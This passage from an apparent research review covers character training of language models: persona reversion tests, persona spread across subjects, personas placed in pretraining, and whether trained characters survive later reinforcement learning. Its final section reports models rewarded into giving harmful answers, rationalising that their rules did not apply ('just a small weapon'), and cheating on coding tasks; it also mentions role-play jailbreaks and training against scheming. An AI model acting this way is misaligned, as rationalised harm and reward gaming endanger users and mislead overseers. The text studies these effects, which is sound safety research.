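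Both stages train low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the network while the original weights stay fixed. The SFT stage uses little data. Olmo 3 Think learned from about 190 times as many examples. But the learning rate in character training is high. The paper prints it as 5⁻⁵, presumably meaning 5 × 10⁻⁵, which would be 50 times the rate in Olmo 3 Instruct's DPO stage. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because adapters usually need higher rates than full training does, but "modest" still describes the amount of data better than the size of each update.

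### Tests of reversion

Maiya and colleagues tried to make the models drop their characters. They took 500 questions that weren't in the training data and added one of eight instructions, such as one to ignore any role-play and answer in a way "that feels true to your real identity". A classifier, also a small language model, then predicted which of the 11 personas each answer came from.

Models that had the constitution only in a system prompt often reverted to the generic helpful assistant. Steering activations towards the persona preserved it well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained models kept their characters best on average, and the full method did better than DPO alone.

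The test is better evidence that training changed the default persona than that it weakened the model's tendency to revert to one. The instruction refers to the model's real identity, and training had changed which character the model associates with that phrase. A model trained to be sarcastic could obey the instruction completely, drop every role and still be sarcastic.

In a second test, the original chat model answered the first question in the default persona, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next answer. The classifier results below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a persona's answers that the classifier identifies with the share of its labels for that persona that are correct.

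| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own transcripts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After DPO alone, the models more often continued in the helpful assistant's voice, because the conversation already contained an answer in that voice. After the full method, they rarely did. The DPO result shows that a newly trained default can still give way to the text in the conversation, much as Li and colleagues' chatbots picked up each other's instructions. However, the test covers only one assistant answer, whereas the Lestat persona weakened over 100 rounds.

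The classifier also had no label for the ordinary assistant, so it had to give a reverted model one of the 11 persona labels. Some reversions may have counted as successes, because the candid, ethical persona that the paper calls *flourishing* is fairly close to a standard assistant. *EigenBench* (2025), in which models judge each other's answers against a constitution, separately checked one persona and found that a Llama model trained to be loving had taken on the loving constitution.

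All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and all the main measurements came from automatic judges or classifiers. Training also lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 54.7% to about 47% with either of two well-meaning personas, although most other scores changed little or rose.

### Data and amount of training in the result

A comparison across models gives the best evidence that training data determine the character a model reverts to. Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without saying which it had picked. A judge model then inferred from the answer which trait had been chosen. They repeated this 25,000 times with about 150 traits and used the results to give each trait an Elo score, a rating computed from pairwise contests, as in chess.

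Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. The models came from different companies and had different pretraining and post-training, but their preferences converged because they had learned from the same kind of answers. Optimization strength alone doesn't predict this, since the same recipe with another constitution produced a different character. However, GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the preferred answers and judged the traits, so it may have been especially good at recognising its own version of a loving assistant.

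Each of these models learned a single voice, as the standard assistant did. Replacing one voice with another shows that the content of the training data determines which persona a model reverts to, but not whether training on a mixture of voices would make it revert less strongly. Testing that would have required training one model on several of the constitutions at once and specifying in the prompt which one to follow.

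The cause of the second stage's gain is also unclear, because that stage added both new data and more training. A control run could have continued DPO on the old pairs for another 375 steps. The LessWrong post *a list of research directions in character training* also asks which transcripts matter, the reflections or the conversations, and whether DPO is the right method for the first stage.

*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) used EigenBench to score checkpoints from a run with the loving constitution. Much of the gain came early in DPO, and some intermediate checkpoints scored as high as the final DPO checkpoint or higher. The score then peaked at the end of the SFT stage. If further DPO on the same pairs had stopped helping, extra steps alone probably don't explain the later gain, and the new transcripts or the change of method are more likely causes. But this is one persona,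 and the score measures how loving the model is, not how well it resists returning to the default assistant.

### Moving the default and widening the range

Changing a model's default is different from widening its range, the set of characters it can play when asked. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) gives a notation that keeps the two apart. It writes the model's answers as

π(y | x, c),

where x is the user's question, y is the answer and c is the system prompt. A persona can score low when c is the default prompt and high when c requests that persona. Character training changes the answers under the default c. Training on many requested personas, as Oh and colleagues did, is meant to change the answers under all the others.

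A user who has chosen a companion's voice benefits only from the range of characters a model can play. After character training, an agent that lost the Paul persona would fall back on a warmer or funnier character than before, but it would still have stopped being Paul. Anthropic raised the same choice in 2024, when it asked whether models should have "unique and coherent characters" or be more customizable.

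It is harder to establish whether a strongly trained character makes a model worse at playing others. *Side Effects of Character Training* comes closest to testing this. The experiment used three versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned, and ran each version with a system prompt for each of the three characters. Other models scored the nine combinations on how loving, sarcastic and misaligned they were.

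| Scale | Variation due to training | Variation due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Sarcastic | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Misaligned | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| All three together | 78.5% | 21.5% |

Training mattered more than the prompt overall, but the prompt still had a considerable effect. For example, a loving prompt undid most of the misaligned model's behaviour. The paper concludes that the loving character is robust to prompts and the misaligned one is brittle. The percentages don't quite support that, because each row describes a scale and averages over all three trained models. The calculation also leaves out interactions, where a prompt works on one trained model but fails on another. Such cases would show that one character is more robust than another.

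The table also doesn't show whether character training narrowed the range, because the original Qwen isn't among the nine combinations. A separate experiment found that the original Qwen responded only weakly to a loving prompt. In the same experiment, training the model on a constitution about mathematical thinking raised its score on that trait by 223 Elo points, whereas putting the constitution only in the prompt lowered the score by 26. Prompting did work well for humour and sarcasm, though.

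Training a model on one character can also change traits that the training didn't target. On the misalignment scale, the sarcastic model scored 140 points above the original Qwen, compared with 115 points for the model trained to be misaligned. A user who asks a character-trained model for a different persona may still get some of these unintended traits.

### A persona placed in pretraining

Whereas Maiya and colleagues replaced an existing assistant persona, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to establish the desired character during pretraining, before an assistant persona existed. They inserted comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each comment, a first-person narrator reflects on the preceding text in light of a written constitution. A special marker precedes each comment and later opens the assistant's turn in chat.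 The comments average 53 tokens and add 0.55% to the training text.

The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One version had the comments in its data throughout pretraining, and another had them only in the final phase. Both trained on the same tokens and then had the same SFT on 300,000 conversations written in the persona's voice, so the comparison holds the content and quantity of training data nearly constant, which few experiments do.

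The early version followed the constitution better than the late version. On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, it also chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often. The gap was about 4 points in smaller models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The late version resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, as well as the early version or better.

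Minder and colleagues conclude that values must be introduced early in training to become deeply rooted. Since the two versions differ in timing, neither explanation of reversion fully accounts for the result. Optimization strength may still play a part, because developers normally lower the learning rate in the final phase, so each late comment probably changed the model less than an early one did.

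The early persona helped on the dilemmas only if post-training used answers in a matching voice, a condition the researchers call persona binding. When they used the original answers to the same prompts instead, the advantage largely disappeared. This fits the persona selection model well. Pretraining made a character available, but whether the assistant became that character depended on the SFT data.

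In another test, the researchers removed every SFT example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The early version still cited those articles 21% as often as it did after full SFT, while a model without the comments never cited them. The assistant had therefore acquired some of the character's knowledge from pretraining alone.

The models' refusals depended heavily on the chat format. Replacing the special marker with the ordinary word "assistant" at test time broke refusals in every version but barely changed the models' values. If only some parts of a default persona depend on the marker, changing the template would remove only some of the pull toward that persona that Yun and colleagues' work suggests.

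Further training on unrelated data also weakened the new default. After 60,000 examples from a chemistry dataset, every version followed the constitution less well, though the early ones still followed it better than the others. On one set of direct harmful requests, the success rate of attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

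One of the jailbreak tests wraps harmful requests in role-play. A model passes it by staying the assistant when a user assigns it another character, which conflicts with playing Lestat unless the model learns which roles to accept. The experiments didn't include harmless personas.

### How far a trained persona spreads

A default persona is useful to developers because it carries over to requests the training data never covered. For the same reason, it may carry over to requests addressed to someone else. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which fine-tuning on stories about human characters gave the assistant some of those characters' traits.

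Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the spread between subjects. They fine-tuned five models on answers about one subject, such as medicine, that all showed either unsafe advice or excessive flattery. They then counted how often the trait appeared in answers about that subject and about others, such as home repairs. Across many training settings, the two rates followed

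Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

where p is the share of answers with the trait. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β says how fast the trait spreads as the model learns it.

If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe advice on half of medical questions would also give it on about 31% of home-repair questions. If training continues until the medical rate is 90%, the home-repair rate would rise to about 61%.

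Learning rate, training time and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mostly moved models along the same line. Gentler training reduced the spread, but mainly because the models had learned less of the trait. In Qwen 2.5 14B, varying weight decay changed the slope by at most 0.13. For a given pair of subjects, the line fit well across models, with an R² of 0.97 from medicine to home repairs. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less reliable for unsafe advice than for flattery.

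If the assistant's manner behaves like these traits, turning down optimization strength would weaken it everywhere, including where developers want it. Flattery appeared at nearly the same rate in new subjects as in the trained one. A helpful tone seems closer to flattery than to dangerous medical advice, so it may spread just as easily. This is a guess, and spreading from medicine to home repairs is also different from spreading from a plain request to one addressed to a vampire.

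The choice of layers changed the slope for unsafe advice but made almost no difference for flattery. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a slope of 0.37 from medicine to home repairs, compared with 0.63 for the first three. Mukherjee and colleagues did not add contrasting examples to the data. In Zhao and colleagues' goblin experiment, such examples reduced the habit under other prompts but not under the training prompt. If the two were still related by the same rising line, they would have fallen together, so the contrasting examples must have changed the relationship between them.

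### Trained characters under later reinforcement learning

Minder and colleagues leave open whether their persona would survive reinforcement learning. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this for another trained character in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Their constitution had three rules about honesty, avoiding harm and not gaming evaluations, and two arbitrary preferences, for America and for six particular cheeses. They taught the model these rules with synthetic documents, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with a judge. They then used further reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking a rule.

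In one experiment, the reward favoured answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests of this kind, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal. When the judge kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%.

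A model trained without the rule against harm resisted about as long, so that rule wasn't what slowed the change. Because of their training, the character-trained models still considered their rules even as the reward changed their behavior. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers.

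More of the character lasted in behaviour that the training did not reward. After reinforcement learning taught the models to cheat on coding tasks, they still cheated about half as often as the original on a set of written tasks. The account of an amplified tilt would predict this, since the reward did not directly favour any behaviour on the written tasks. Khursheed and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. In one, later capabilities training only slightly weakened the effects of training against scheming, but in another, a small share of conflicting examples erased the effects of alignment training.

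A preference can fade in later training even when the reward is neutral toward it. Of the two arbitrary preferences, the taste in cheese mostly lasted through both kinds of reinforcement learning, but the preference for America often faded, including when the judge was still rewarding adherence to the constitution.
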